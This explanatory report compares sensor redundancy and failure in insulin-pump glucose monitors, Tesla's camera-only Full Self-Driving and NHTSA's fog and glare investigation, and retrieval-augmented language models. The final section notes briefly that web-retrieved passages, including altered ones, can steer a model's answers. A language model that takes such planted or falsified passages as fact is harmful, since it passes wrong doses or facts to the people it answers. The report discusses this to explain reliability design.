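Researchers usually summarise a sensor's accuracy as its mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average size of its error as a percentage of a reference blood measurement. In *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016) cite a comparison of two monitors in home use, which had MARDs of 12.2% and 19.9%. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages, so some readings were much further off. Blauw and colleagues consider an average near 12% acceptable for automated dosing and see the occasional large error as the real problem. Sensors were also less accurate when glucose was low, which is when a mistaken extra dose does the most harm. Newer sensors have MARDs below 10%, according to *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system*.

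Part of the error comes from delay, because glucose takes time to pass from the blood into the surrounding fluid, and the sensor and its software add further delay. *A Novel Needle-Injectable Millimeter scale Wireless Electrochemical Glucose Sensing Platform* reports a delay of more than 12 minutes for commercial products, compared with 5.25 minutes for its own prototype. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a 12-minute delay makes the reading 24 mg/dL too high, so the display would show 94 mg/dL when the true value was 70.

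Accuracy also changes over a sensor's life. Tauschmann, Allen and colleagues (2016) note in *Sensor Life and Overnight Closed Loop* that it is lowest on the first day. Blauw and colleagues attribute errors in the first hours to inflammation around the new sensor, and later loss of signal to material from the body that builds up on it. Some drugs also interfere. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) can react at the electrode of some sensors and make glucose look higher than it is. Participants in at least one accuracy study were not allowed to take such drugs.

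False lows often come from lying on the sensor. *Unsupervised Retrospective Detection of Pressure Induced Failures in Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* explains that pressure at the site changes how glucose and oxygen reach the sensor. Blauw and colleagues report that the drop lasts 15 to 30 minutes and happens mainly at night. If the pump normally delivers 1 unit an hour and stops for half an hour, the wearer misses half a unit. With the correction factor above, that leaves glucose 25 mg/dL higher than it would have been.

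One such episode does little harm, but repeated episodes can disrupt treatment. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a report on one child, describes a recurring pattern in which pressure or local cooling produced a false low, the system reduced or stopped insulin, and glucose often rebounded too high. In several cases someone had to intervene manually. False lows are not rare in hospital either. O'Connor and colleagues, whose analysis appears in *What was new at the 2023 American Diabetes Association meeting?*, found that 17% of 268 hospital patients wearing Dexcom monitors had at least one false reading below 70 mg/dL. That figure covers false lows from any cause.

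### The FreeStyle Libre 3 correction

Pressure faults pass within an hour, but a manufacturing fault can last as long as the sensor and affect many people at once. On 24 November 2025, Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read too low for an extended period.

Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines. In the United States, the correction covered about 3 million sensors from that line, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used. Worldwide, the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States. It called these events and deaths "potentially associated" with the fault.

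The FDA put the recall in its most serious class on 4 February 2026. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* says Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January. Some of the increase may come from people who reported earlier injuries after hearing the warning. The figures do not give an injury rate, because the injury count is worldwide and the count of 3 million sensors covers only the United States.

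The notice describes how people's own decisions can cause harm when they see a false low. They may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay an insulin dose. The notice mentions connected insulin devices in its instructions for finding a sensor's serial number, but does not report how many of the injured people used an automated pump, or whether any pump gave a wrong dose. The 860 injuries and seven deaths are therefore evidence about false glucose readings, not a count of failures in automated delivery.

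The same fault could still have affected a pump. Abbott's guide for prescribers lists the Libre 3 Plus for use with the iLet and twiist automated systems, and Tandem Diabetes' *FreeStyle Libre Sensor Compatibility* covers its use with the t:slim X2 pump. A pump acting on a falsely low reading would deliver too little insulin, even if the wearer made no mistake.

Libre 3 sensors have also had the opposite fault. In September 2024, the FDA gave its most serious classification to a recall of a limited number of sensors that might read too high, Medical Device Network reports. An automated pump would respond to a falsely high reading by delivering too much insulin.

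### Checking one sensor without another

According to Abbott's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, users' reports of incorrect low readings revealed the 2025 fault. A user can catch such an error with a finger-prick test, which uses a separate meter to measure glucose in a drop of blood. Slovenske novice's *Naprava bi jim morala rešiti življenje, a jih je ubila!*, a newspaper account based on NBC News reporting, describes a 71-year-old woman who went to the emergency department several times because her sensor showed low glucose. A finger-prick test at the hospital showed a normal level.

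In its notice, the FDA advises users to rely on a meter when the sensor reading doesn't match their symptoms or expectations. That works only if they notice a mismatch, and someone asleep may not. The meter can also be wrong, and recalibrating an accurate sensor to a wrong meter reading makes the sensor less accurate. Blauw and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the calibration alone when the two readings agree within their normal error, and taking a second or third finger-prick when they don't, so that the software can discard an outlier.

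Software can also look for implausible glucose readings. Glucose does not normally fall by 40 mg/dL in five minutes, so a drop of that size suggests pressure on the sensor. Baysal, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *A Novel Method to Detect Pressure-Induced Sensor Attenuations (PISA)*, developed a real-time detector that uses only the sensor's readings, with no information about meals, insulin doses or finger-pricks.

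Faults caused by pressure on the sensor are hard to distinguish from real changes in glucose. One Bayesian method looks for them by checking whether a recording is as smooth as a glucose signal should be. It found 61.5% of the pressure faults in simulated data, with 0.24 false alarms a day, and 57.3% in recordings from real Dexcom G6 sensors. The method analyzed completed recordings, whereas a pump has to decide within minutes.

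If the detector mistakes a true low for a pressure fault, the pump keeps delivering insulin to someone who needs it to stop, which could be worse than the fault itself. A steady bias, like the one in the recalled Libre 3 sensors, may produce no sudden change for the detector to find.

Adding the record of insulin doses allows a broader model-based check. If the pump has delivered plenty of insulin and glucose readings keep rising, something is wrong with the sensor, the insulin supply or the model's assumptions. An unreported meal produces a similar pattern, so the detector has to allow for food.

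*Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* applies this idea to the infusion set, the tubing and small tube under the skin that carry the insulin. Its algorithm learned its alarm settings from 62 insertions in 20 patients. It caught 71.8% of failures and gave 0.28 false alarms a day, or nearly one per infusion set, since patients usually change sets every three days. It performed similarly on two other data sets. The evidence came mainly from pumps without automatic dosing.

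An infusion-set detector also has an easier task than one for pressure faults. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* notes that the patient replaces the set whatever has gone wrong with it, so the detector does not need to identify the cause. But a pump has to distinguish a pressure fault from a true low, because the two call for opposite responses.

### Dose limits and fallbacks

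Since the checks miss some faults, designers also limit what the pump may do. The earliest automated systems could only reduce or suspend insulin when glucose was low or approaching a low, so a falsely high reading could not make them give an extra dose. Blauw and colleagues describe an intermediate type that may also add insulin, but only when glucose reaches or approaches a set upper limit. Systems that continually adjust insulin to reach a target glucose level can help more, but they can also do more harm.

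A cap on the delivery rate limits how quickly harm builds up. If a pump may add at most c units an hour for t hours, and F is the correction factor, the extra fall in glucose can be no more than

c × t × F

If a pump can deliver at most 2 extra units of insulin an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, half an hour of falsely high sensor readings can lower glucose by at most 50 mg/dL. Six hours of false readings would allow 12 extra units, easily enough to cause severely low glucose. A cap on each dose therefore also needs a limit on the total or the duration. The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX lacked such a limit too.

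The Omnipod 5 system is an example of a product with a time limit. It triggered an alarm called "Automated Delivery Restriction" when high or low glucose did not resolve. Omnipod later changed how the system handles alarms so that users could stay in automated mode more easily, and the updated system has a "Check Blood Glucose" advisory alarm.

Omnipod's guidance for clinicians covers the new alarm. Fewer interruptions make automation more useful, but they also let it run for longer on sensor readings that may be wrong.

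Blauw and colleagues recommend that the pump return to the patient's preset background rate after 10 to 20 minutes without sensor data, so that some insulin keeps flowing. A wrong but plausible reading would not trigger this fallback.

Stopping insulin as a precaution is also risky. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026) reports that a safety check in some pumps detected blockages that did not exist and stopped insulin that patients needed until the user responded. The glucose sensor was not involved. As of 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

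Before allowing automated systems to be sold, the FDA has required evidence that severe lows, severe highs and ketoacidosis do not become more common with their use. Sensor makers also compare their devices with laboratory measurements. *Accuracy and Safety of Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (Garg, Kipnes and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison at 12 US sites, with clinic visits near the start, middle and end of the sensor's 10.5 days of use. Because these studies test a design on a sample of sensors, they cannot rule out a later fault on one production line.

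### What a second sensor adds

Castle, Pitts and colleagues (2012), in *The accuracy benefit of multiple amperometric glucose sensors*, measured how much extra sensors reduce error. Nineteen adults with type 1 diabetes each wore four Dexcom sensors during two nine-hour sessions, while researchers measured their blood glucose every 15 minutes. With one sensor, 2.6% of readings were wrong by at least 50%. With four, the share fell to 0.4%. Such errors are rare but can be serious. In the dosing example above, a reading 50% too high would lead to an insulin dose that lowers glucose from 180 to 30 mg/dL.

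The average error fell less, from 14.8% to 11.6%. If the four sensors had independent errors of similar size, averaging them would have roughly halved the error, to about 7.4%. The smaller improvement suggests that the sensors shared part of their error, perhaps because of delay or calibration. Two sensors also gave a significant improvement, even when they were only 7 mm apart.

That result raises the possibility of putting both sensors in one device. In a trial with 23 adults, a single-insertion sensor with two electrodes had an average error of 10.1%, compared with 11.4% and 12.0% for the individual electrodes. It also displayed readings more of the time. But on the two days when researchers used laboratory blood measurements, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

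McAuley, Dang and colleagues (2015) describe a more varied design that combines an electrochemical sensor with an optical one. Because the two sensors work differently, they may fail for different reasons. Two Libre 3 sensors from the faulty production line would not offer this protection, because both could have the same fault.

Despite these gains, Blauw and colleagues found no agreement on whether automated systems need a second sensor. A second sensor would provide a backup if the first lost its connection, and could cover the hours when a replacement is still settling. But the patient has to wear another device, and simply averaging the two readings lets a bad sensor distort a good one's reading.

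Measuring something other than glucose may also help. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the Libre Duo, the first wearable monitor for both glucose and ketones. High ketones could show that a patient is getting too little insulin even if the glucose reading looks safe. But fasting can also raise them, so high ketones would not prove that the glucose sensor is wrong.

### Benefits despite the sensor's faults

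Automated delivery has helped patients even with these imperfect sensors. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes* describes two randomised crossover trials in adults at home. One tested automated delivery in the evening and overnight for two months, and the other day and night for three months. In both, participants spent more time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL and less time with low glucose than when they used a pump and sensor without full automation. Their HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, also improved.

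These results already include the effects of ordinary sensor errors, because participants wore real sensors in daily life. The comparison treatment also used a glucose sensor, so patients would still have depended on one with the automation turned off. A person would then have made the treatment decisions. People might notice symptoms that the pump cannot detect, but they also sleep and get tired of making these decisions. Trials lasting a few months are much less informative about rare manufacturing faults, which may appear only after millions of sensors are in use.

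## Tesla's camera-only driving system

Since 2021, Tesla has moved to using cameras alone for driving. Each car has several, so it still has a view of the road if one lens breaks. But the cameras are all channels of the car's one main sensing modality, a kind of sensor defined by its physics, such as camera, radar or lidar. This exposes the car to common-cause failure, because low sun, fog or dust can spoil several cameras' views at once.

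The cameras feed a system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while a human driver watches and stays ready to take over. Unlike MCAS and most insulin-dosing programs, FSD relies on neural networks, which Tesla trains on recorded driving.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD crashes in poor visibility since October 2024. Its main concern is whether the system detects when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warns the driver in time.

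### What fog and glare do to a camera

A camera only receives light, so its picture depends on the light around it and on the contrast between an object and its background, according to *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. A small grey animal on a grey road at night is hard for a camera to detect.

Radar transmits its own radio waves and times the echo. The waves travel out and back at the speed of light c, so an echo that returns after time t gives

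distance = c × t / 2

Radar measures distance by timing radio echoes. An echo from a car 100 metres ahead returns in about 0.67 millionths of a second. Its frequency shifts with the relative speed of the two vehicles, so radar can also measure how fast the gap is closing. Lidar times laser pulses in the same way. A camera image contains no distance measurements, so Tesla's neural network has to infer distances from the size and position of objects, their motion between frames and overlapping camera views.

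Fog weakens a camera's evidence in a predictable way. A common definition of visibility, V, is the distance at which a black object against the sky keeps only 2% of its contrast. At any other distance d, the share it keeps is

e^(−3.9 × d / V)

In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, a dark car 50 metres ahead keeps about 14% of its contrast. The loss is the same for every camera facing that car because the fog between them is the same.

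Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets, so most of the signal passes through. Lidar uses laser light with a much shorter wavelength, which fog droplets scatter as they do the visible light cameras rely on. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* therefore overstates lidar's performance in thick fog when it argues that the conditions troubling FSD's cameras have little effect on radar or lidar. Lidar has a clearer advantage over cameras in darkness, because it supplies its own light.

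Glare affects only the cameras that face the sun. Once a pixel reaches its maximum brightness, detail in that part of the picture is lost. The rear cameras may have a clear view, but they cannot show what is ahead.

### Detecting a degraded view

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is supposed to detect when the camera images are no longer clear enough and warn the driver.

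At least part of the system appears to be a learned classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the regulator asks about two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, including the size of their training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the thresholds at which they act.

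A classifier of this kind typically scores each image on how badly something obscures the view, and acts when the score passes a threshold. As with the pressure detectors for glucose sensors, a more sensitive setting also produces more false alarms, and drivers who get many learn to ignore them. NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases.

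The detector also has to use the cameras' own images to assess how well the cameras are working. It can learn to recognise fog, but a grey patch may hide a lorry or an empty road. A radar reading would show which, but the car doesn't have one.

Even a correct alert may come too late. If a driver needs 2.5 seconds to respond, a car travelling at 65 mph, or 29 metres a second, covers about 73 metres before the brakes act. Firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 60 metres, so the alert has to come at least 133 metres before the obstacle. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, a system that alerts the driver only when it has trouble with a particular object will do so too late. It has to react to the fog itself, by warning the driver early or by slowing down.

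On the same assumptions, a car whose cameras can see 100 metres ahead can stop in time from about 53 mph. A speed cap tied to visibility would be an authority limit, but setting it would still require a sound estimate of how far the cameras can see.

In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the intervals that matter in this calculation: from when fog or glare first appears to when the system detects it, from detection to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD disengages. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A yellow alert without a chime is less annoying when it is false, but a driver who has stopped paying close attention is more likely to miss it.

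The driver is a weaker backup than a second kind of sensor would be, because human eyes also depend on light, and fog that obscures the cameras' view also obscures the driver's. Drivers do have some advantages over cameras, since they can lower a sun visor, move their heads or decide that the road is too dangerous and slow down. But they have to be watching, and NHTSA suspects that some drivers in the crashes did not know that FSD had reached its limits or that they needed to intervene.

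NHTSA has separately told Tesla that it is worried about a function that recommends FSD when the driver may be unable to supervise continuously. It thinks this could encourage drowsy drivers to rely on the system. A crash in October 2026 may be an extreme example. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or established that poor visibility played a part.

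### The federal investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that occurred after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car hit and killed a pedestrian. Another involved a reported injury.

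The fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, involved a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla reported this one seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that this step means the regulator has found enough to suggest a safety problem may be real and significant. It does not mean NHTSA has decided on a recall. The estimated number of vehicles rose to 3,203,754 and the number of crashes to nine, while the totals for deaths and injuries remained at one each. NHTSA was also looking at six more recent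 incidents that might be related.

The upgrade also narrowed the question. In 2024 NHTSA had asked whether FSD reacted appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026 it defined the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

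The late alerts suggest that the detector reacted to the loss of useful images rather than to the conditions that cause it. By then, as the stopping-distance example shows, the driver may have no time left to respond.

Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier alert could have affected a crash without preventing it, by reducing the speed of impact or by giving the driver a chance to respond that he or she might not have taken. The nine cases come from crash reports, which leave out every occasion on which the system recognised fog and the driver took over safely, so they cannot show how often the update works. They do show that it left a substantial gap, since by Tesla's account it would have made no difference to the other six crashes.

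The count of nine is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate inquiry into reporting delays, NHTSA says it found numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

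Another update, "direct photon counting", may reduce the problem. Tesla announced it in April 2025 and said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In March 2026 NHTSA noted the claim but did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Judging by the name, the method works from the camera's raw measurements of light instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail that processing discards, but not detail from a pixel that the sun has driven to its maximum, or light that fog has scattered before it reaches the lens. In its July letter, NHTSA requested test results and asked whether the method would have improved detection in each crash.

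### The document called "Radar Saves Us"

In the same letter, NHTSA asks about an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla provided during the preliminary evaluation. The agency requests related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments, and an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. If so, it could show that the company knew of a safety gap when it sold the cars. But Electrek admits that it does not know the document's contents. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, a Romanian report, is more cautious and notes that the title could be literal or ironic, or could refer to one narrow technical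 case.

NHTSA has the document, so the agency's description is better evidence of its contents than the title. In its letter, NHTSA calls the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. We can infer the document's subject from this description, but not whether Tesla concluded that removing radar was a mistake.

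Tesla's answer was originally due on 12 August 2026, and failing to respond could bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, including the one about the radar document. NHTSA agreed to a new deadline of 23 September.

Much of the evidence may stay out of public view. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its data on photon counting in low visibility confidential because competitors could learn from it. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In October 2026, Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way.

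The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on newly identified federal filings. Autopilot is an older Tesla driver-assistance system. The filings are partly redacted, and without more detail the three deaths are not evidence that cameras failed in poor light.

### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that radar made the cars' perception worse. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", he wrote, referring to the signal-to-noise ratio, the amount of useful information compared with random error. In 2025 he argued that disagreements between cameras, radar and lidar could reduce safety.

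Older car radars measure height poorly, so a stopped car and a sign above the road can produce similar echoes. If the camera shows a clear road and the radar indicates an obstacle, the car has to either brake or keep going, and either choice can be wrong.

In an example with invented figures, the camera finds 99% of obstacles in clear weather and 40% in fog, while radar finds 95% in both. The camera causes one false braking event per 10,000 miles and radar causes five. The sensors miss obstacles independently and never give a false alarm at the same moment.

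| Rule | Found in clear weather | Found in fog | False braking per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 99% | 40% | 1 |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 99.95% | 97% | 6 |
| Brake only if both do | 94% | 38% | 0 |

In clear weather, braking when either the camera or the radar signals raises the detection rate by less than one percentage point and produces six times as many false alarms. Most driving happens in clear weather, so Musk's argument has some force there. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking is worse than using the camera alone, even in fog. Radar helps in this example if the car gives it more weight when visibility is poor, which again requires the car to detect poor visibility.

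Musk also argues that people drive with their eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial networks should be enough. Human driving shows that sight can be sufficient in most conditions, but not that Tesla's present cameras and software match human sight, and people also crash in fog and glare. Jalopnik replies that there is no reason to limit a car to human senses when better ones are available.

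Cost is another argument for using only cameras. TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* notes that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses more expensive equipment such as laser sensors (lidar). Avoiding that expense could make driver assistance affordable for more people. The argument is weaker against radar, which many ordinary cars already use for adaptive cruise control.

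Musk's position on radar is less absolute than his public statements suggest. In messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He maintained that no such radar existed when Tesla chose cameras alone, and that ordinary radar did more harm than good. Electrek replies that high-resolution imaging radar has since become widely available. By Musk's reasoning, the 2021 decision may have been right given the radar Tesla had then, but could be wrong now.

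A second NHTSA inquiry, also relevant to the claim about noise, concerned Teslas that braked unexpectedly, often on fast roads in sunshine, where shadows crossed the road and nothing was ahead. NHTSA closed it in mid-2026. According to The Brake Report, reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025, with three more since the start of 2026. Most drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator, and no car stopped completely or left its lane as a result.

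Tesla's defenders can fairly cite the decline in complaints, which came without a return to radar. It suggests that better software can remove many false detections from a camera-only system, though complaints are a rough measure and can fall for other reasons. But NHTSA found that the timing of the complaints and field data matched Tesla's mid-2021 move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If radar had been the main source of false braking, removing it should have reduced complaints immediately.

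The closure of the unexpected-braking inquiry also provides little evidence about how the system performs in fog. That inquiry concerned the detection of obstacles that did not exist, but in the visibility crashes the system failed to detect vehicles.

The strength of the case against relying on cameras alone depends on what the car does when they fail. If the car reliably detects the failure and slows down in time, the lack of radar is only an inconvenience, but a car that misses the failure has no independent sensor to correct it. The nine crashes NHTSA identified are evidence that cars have missed such failures, but they don't establish how often this happens or how many of the crashes radar would have prevented.

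### How a learned system combines sensors

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one estimate. In its simplest form it is a weighted average. Suppose that a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to the car ahead, with typical errors of 3 metres and 1 metre, and that their errors are independent. The average with the smallest expected error weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error. The weights are in the ratio 1/9 to 1, so

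estimate = 0.1 × camera + 0.9 × radar

The combined distance estimate is typically off by about 0.95 metres, slightly better than radar alone. But if the radar detects the wrong object and its reading is 40 metres too far, the combined estimate will be 36 metres too far, even when the camera is exactly right. The weights that work best in ordinary conditions therefore make the car depend almost entirely on radar, even when the radar is wrong.

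A learned system does not start with fixed weights. One common design works in three stages:

1. A separate network for each sensor turns its raw data into features, lists of numbers that represent things such as edges, surfaces and movement.
2. The system places the features from all the sensors on a shared map of the surroundings, often as seen from above, so that a camera's view of a car and the lidar points from it land in the same place.
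3. Further layers of the network combine the features and produce a list of objects with their positions and speeds.

During training, the system compares this list with the correct one and adjusts all the networks to reduce the error. How much it relies on each sensor depends on what reduces the error on the training data, rather than on a value set by engineers.

This can produce the same lopsided result as the weighted average. Lidar measures distance very precisely in clear weather. If most of the training data comes from clear weather, the system can get distances right from lidar alone, so training may do little to improve its ability to estimate them from images. The camera network may then contribute mostly colour and labels. If such a model loses its lidar data, it may perform worse than a model trained only on cameras, which had to learn distance from images.

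Engineers can counter this by hiding one sensor during part of the training, a method usually called modality dropout or sensor dropout. Suppose that they hide the lidar data in 20% of examples and the camera images in another 20%. Training then minimises

0.6 × E(both) + 0.2 × E(camera only) + 0.2 × E(lidar only)

where E is the average error with those inputs. The system can no longer score well by ignoring the camera, because in a fifth of the examples it has nothing else. The cost is that the network spends some of its capacity on situations that rarely arise, which can make it slightly less accurate when both sensors work.

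Hiding a sensor during training prepares the model for a missing input, but not for the misleading images that fog and glare produce. A foggy image still shows a road, sky and perhaps a few clear lane markings, so the network may treat the absence of a visible car as good evidence that no car is there. The training data therefore has to include degraded images with correct labels. Engineers can record real fog or add simulated fog, glare and noise to clear recordings. Simulation is cheaper, but a model can learn the quirks of simulated fog and still fail in real fog.

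The number of sensors on a car is a poor measure of its redundancy. A better test is to remove each sensor in turn, then corrupt each in turn, and compare the model's performance with that of models trained only on the remaining sensors. A model that fails without lidar has the same weakness as a single-sensor car, even if its car also has a dozen cameras.

### Robotaxis and the missing driver

Tesla's system cannot fall back on handing control to a driver when the car has none. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in a small number of Cybercabs, which normally have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). That document opened an inquiry into how Tesla certified that the vehicle meets federal standards. The inquiry is separate from the visibility investigation.

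Tesla's guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the Cybercab's operating conditions, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. When such a car detects that its view is degraded, it has to respond by itself, for example by slowing down, pulling over or not starting the trip.

Tesla already applies one such restriction by limiting the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin. The service began in June 2025, running from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m., then to 11 p.m. DonanımHaber reports that Musk named detecting objects in low light as one of the main obstacles to longer hours. Limiting the hours reduces driving in the dark but does not protect against sudden fog in the afternoon.

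Waymo has taken the opposite approach, and its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. Waymo's cars have accidents too, and one ran over a cat. More sensors give the software more evidence, but the software still has to interpret it and predict what an animal or a person will do next.

It is tempting to settle the argument by comparing the two companies' crash rates, but the figures measure different things. FSD in a private car has a human supervisor who prevents some of the crashes it would otherwise have. Its crash rate is roughly

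dangerous mistakes per mile × share that the driver fails to correct

Suppose that a supervised system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and that drivers correct 99% of these mistakes. It will crash once every million miles. A driverless car that makes one dangerous mistake every 200,000 miles makes them 20 times less often, but it will crash five times as often because nobody is there to correct them.

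The cars also drive in different places. A robotaxi works within a chosen area, mostly on city streets, while a private owner may use FSD on long motorway journeys with far fewer junctions and pedestrians per mile. Companies may count different events as crashes, and Tesla's late and incomplete reports add to the doubt. In a letter to NHTSA that relied on a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) said that Tesla's claims that FSD is safer than human drivers rest on weak and misleading analysis.

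Even a fair comparison of crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also use different software, maps and rules for when to stop. A more informative test would be to run the same software on recordings from a car with cameras, radar and lidar, with different sensors' data removed, and count the obstacles it misses in fog, glare and darkness. The software would need to be trained separately for each combination of sensors, because a model trained with lidar would be a poor test of what cameras can do alone.

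## Language models that answer from one retrieved document

A language model answers questions using text from its training and its prompt. Many chatbots and search engines now fetch documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Companies use RAG because a model's training ends on some date and leaves out private and specialised material. With RAG, they can update the documents without retraining the model.

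A false retrieved document can affect a language model's answer much as a false sensor reading affects a pump or an aircraft. If the system retrieves documents from the web, anyone who publishes a page may be supplying its evidence.

### From question to answer

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe three parts of a typical RAG system: a collection of documents, a retriever that searches it and a language model that writes the answer. They work together in five steps:

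1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages. An embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts each passage into a vector. A retrieval index stores the vectors.
2. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts it into a vector too.
3. The retriever compares the question's vector with those in the index and returns the k passages that match best.
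4. Software joins the developer's instructions, the k passages and the question into one prompt.
5. The language model writes an answer from that prompt.

The comparison in step 3 often uses cosine similarity. If q is the question's vector and d is a passage's vector,

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions matter. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The question is (0.8, 0.6), and the three passages are A (0.6, 0.8), B (1, 0) and C (0, 1). All have length 1, so the similarities are 0.96 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. With k = 2, the retriever returns A and B.

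The retriever's score measures how closely a passage matches the question's subject and meaning, not whether the passage is true. If one passage gives a drug dose as 50 mg and an altered copy gives 500 mg, their vectors will be nearly the same, and the retriever will rank them close together.

A basic retriever returns a fixed number of passages (k) whether or not any of them contains the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small RAG system with k = 3. One question was how many escalators the Burj Khalifa has. No passage in the index supported an answer, but the retriever still returned three passages for the prompt.

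### Several passages, one source

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a village library opens on Saturdays, and the retriever returns five passages. One comes from the library's website and gives its opening hours. The others cover the library's budget, the history of its building, a book sale and the opening hours of a library in the next town. Only the first passage answers the question, so if it is out of date, none of the other four will contradict it. Retrieving 20 passages instead of five does not help if the extra 15 don't give the library's Saturday hours either.

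Splitting documents into passages can also make one page look like several. In one test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) cut documents into 512-word passages, each overlapping the next by 256 words. Engineers overlap passages so that a sentence near a cut keeps its context. But with an overlap this large, most sentences appear in two passages, and both may reach the prompt. Pages that copy one another cause the same problem on a larger scale.

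### When a passage contradicts the model's training

The model may have learned the answer in training, which gives the system a possible second source. But a retrieved passage that contradicts the training may still be correct, because the facts may have changed since then. One of the main purposes of RAG is to provide such updates, so designers cannot simply have the model reject every passage that disagrees with what it learned.

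In Fasolino's system, the passages completely overrode the model's own knowledge. He used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and prompted it to answer only from the passages or reply "Not enough information". He asked 37 questions, mostly about well-known facts, and repeated them for 147 runs in each condition. The model was right in 83.7% of runs when it had no passages and was instructed to use its own knowledge, and in 77.6% when it had the passages the retriever found.

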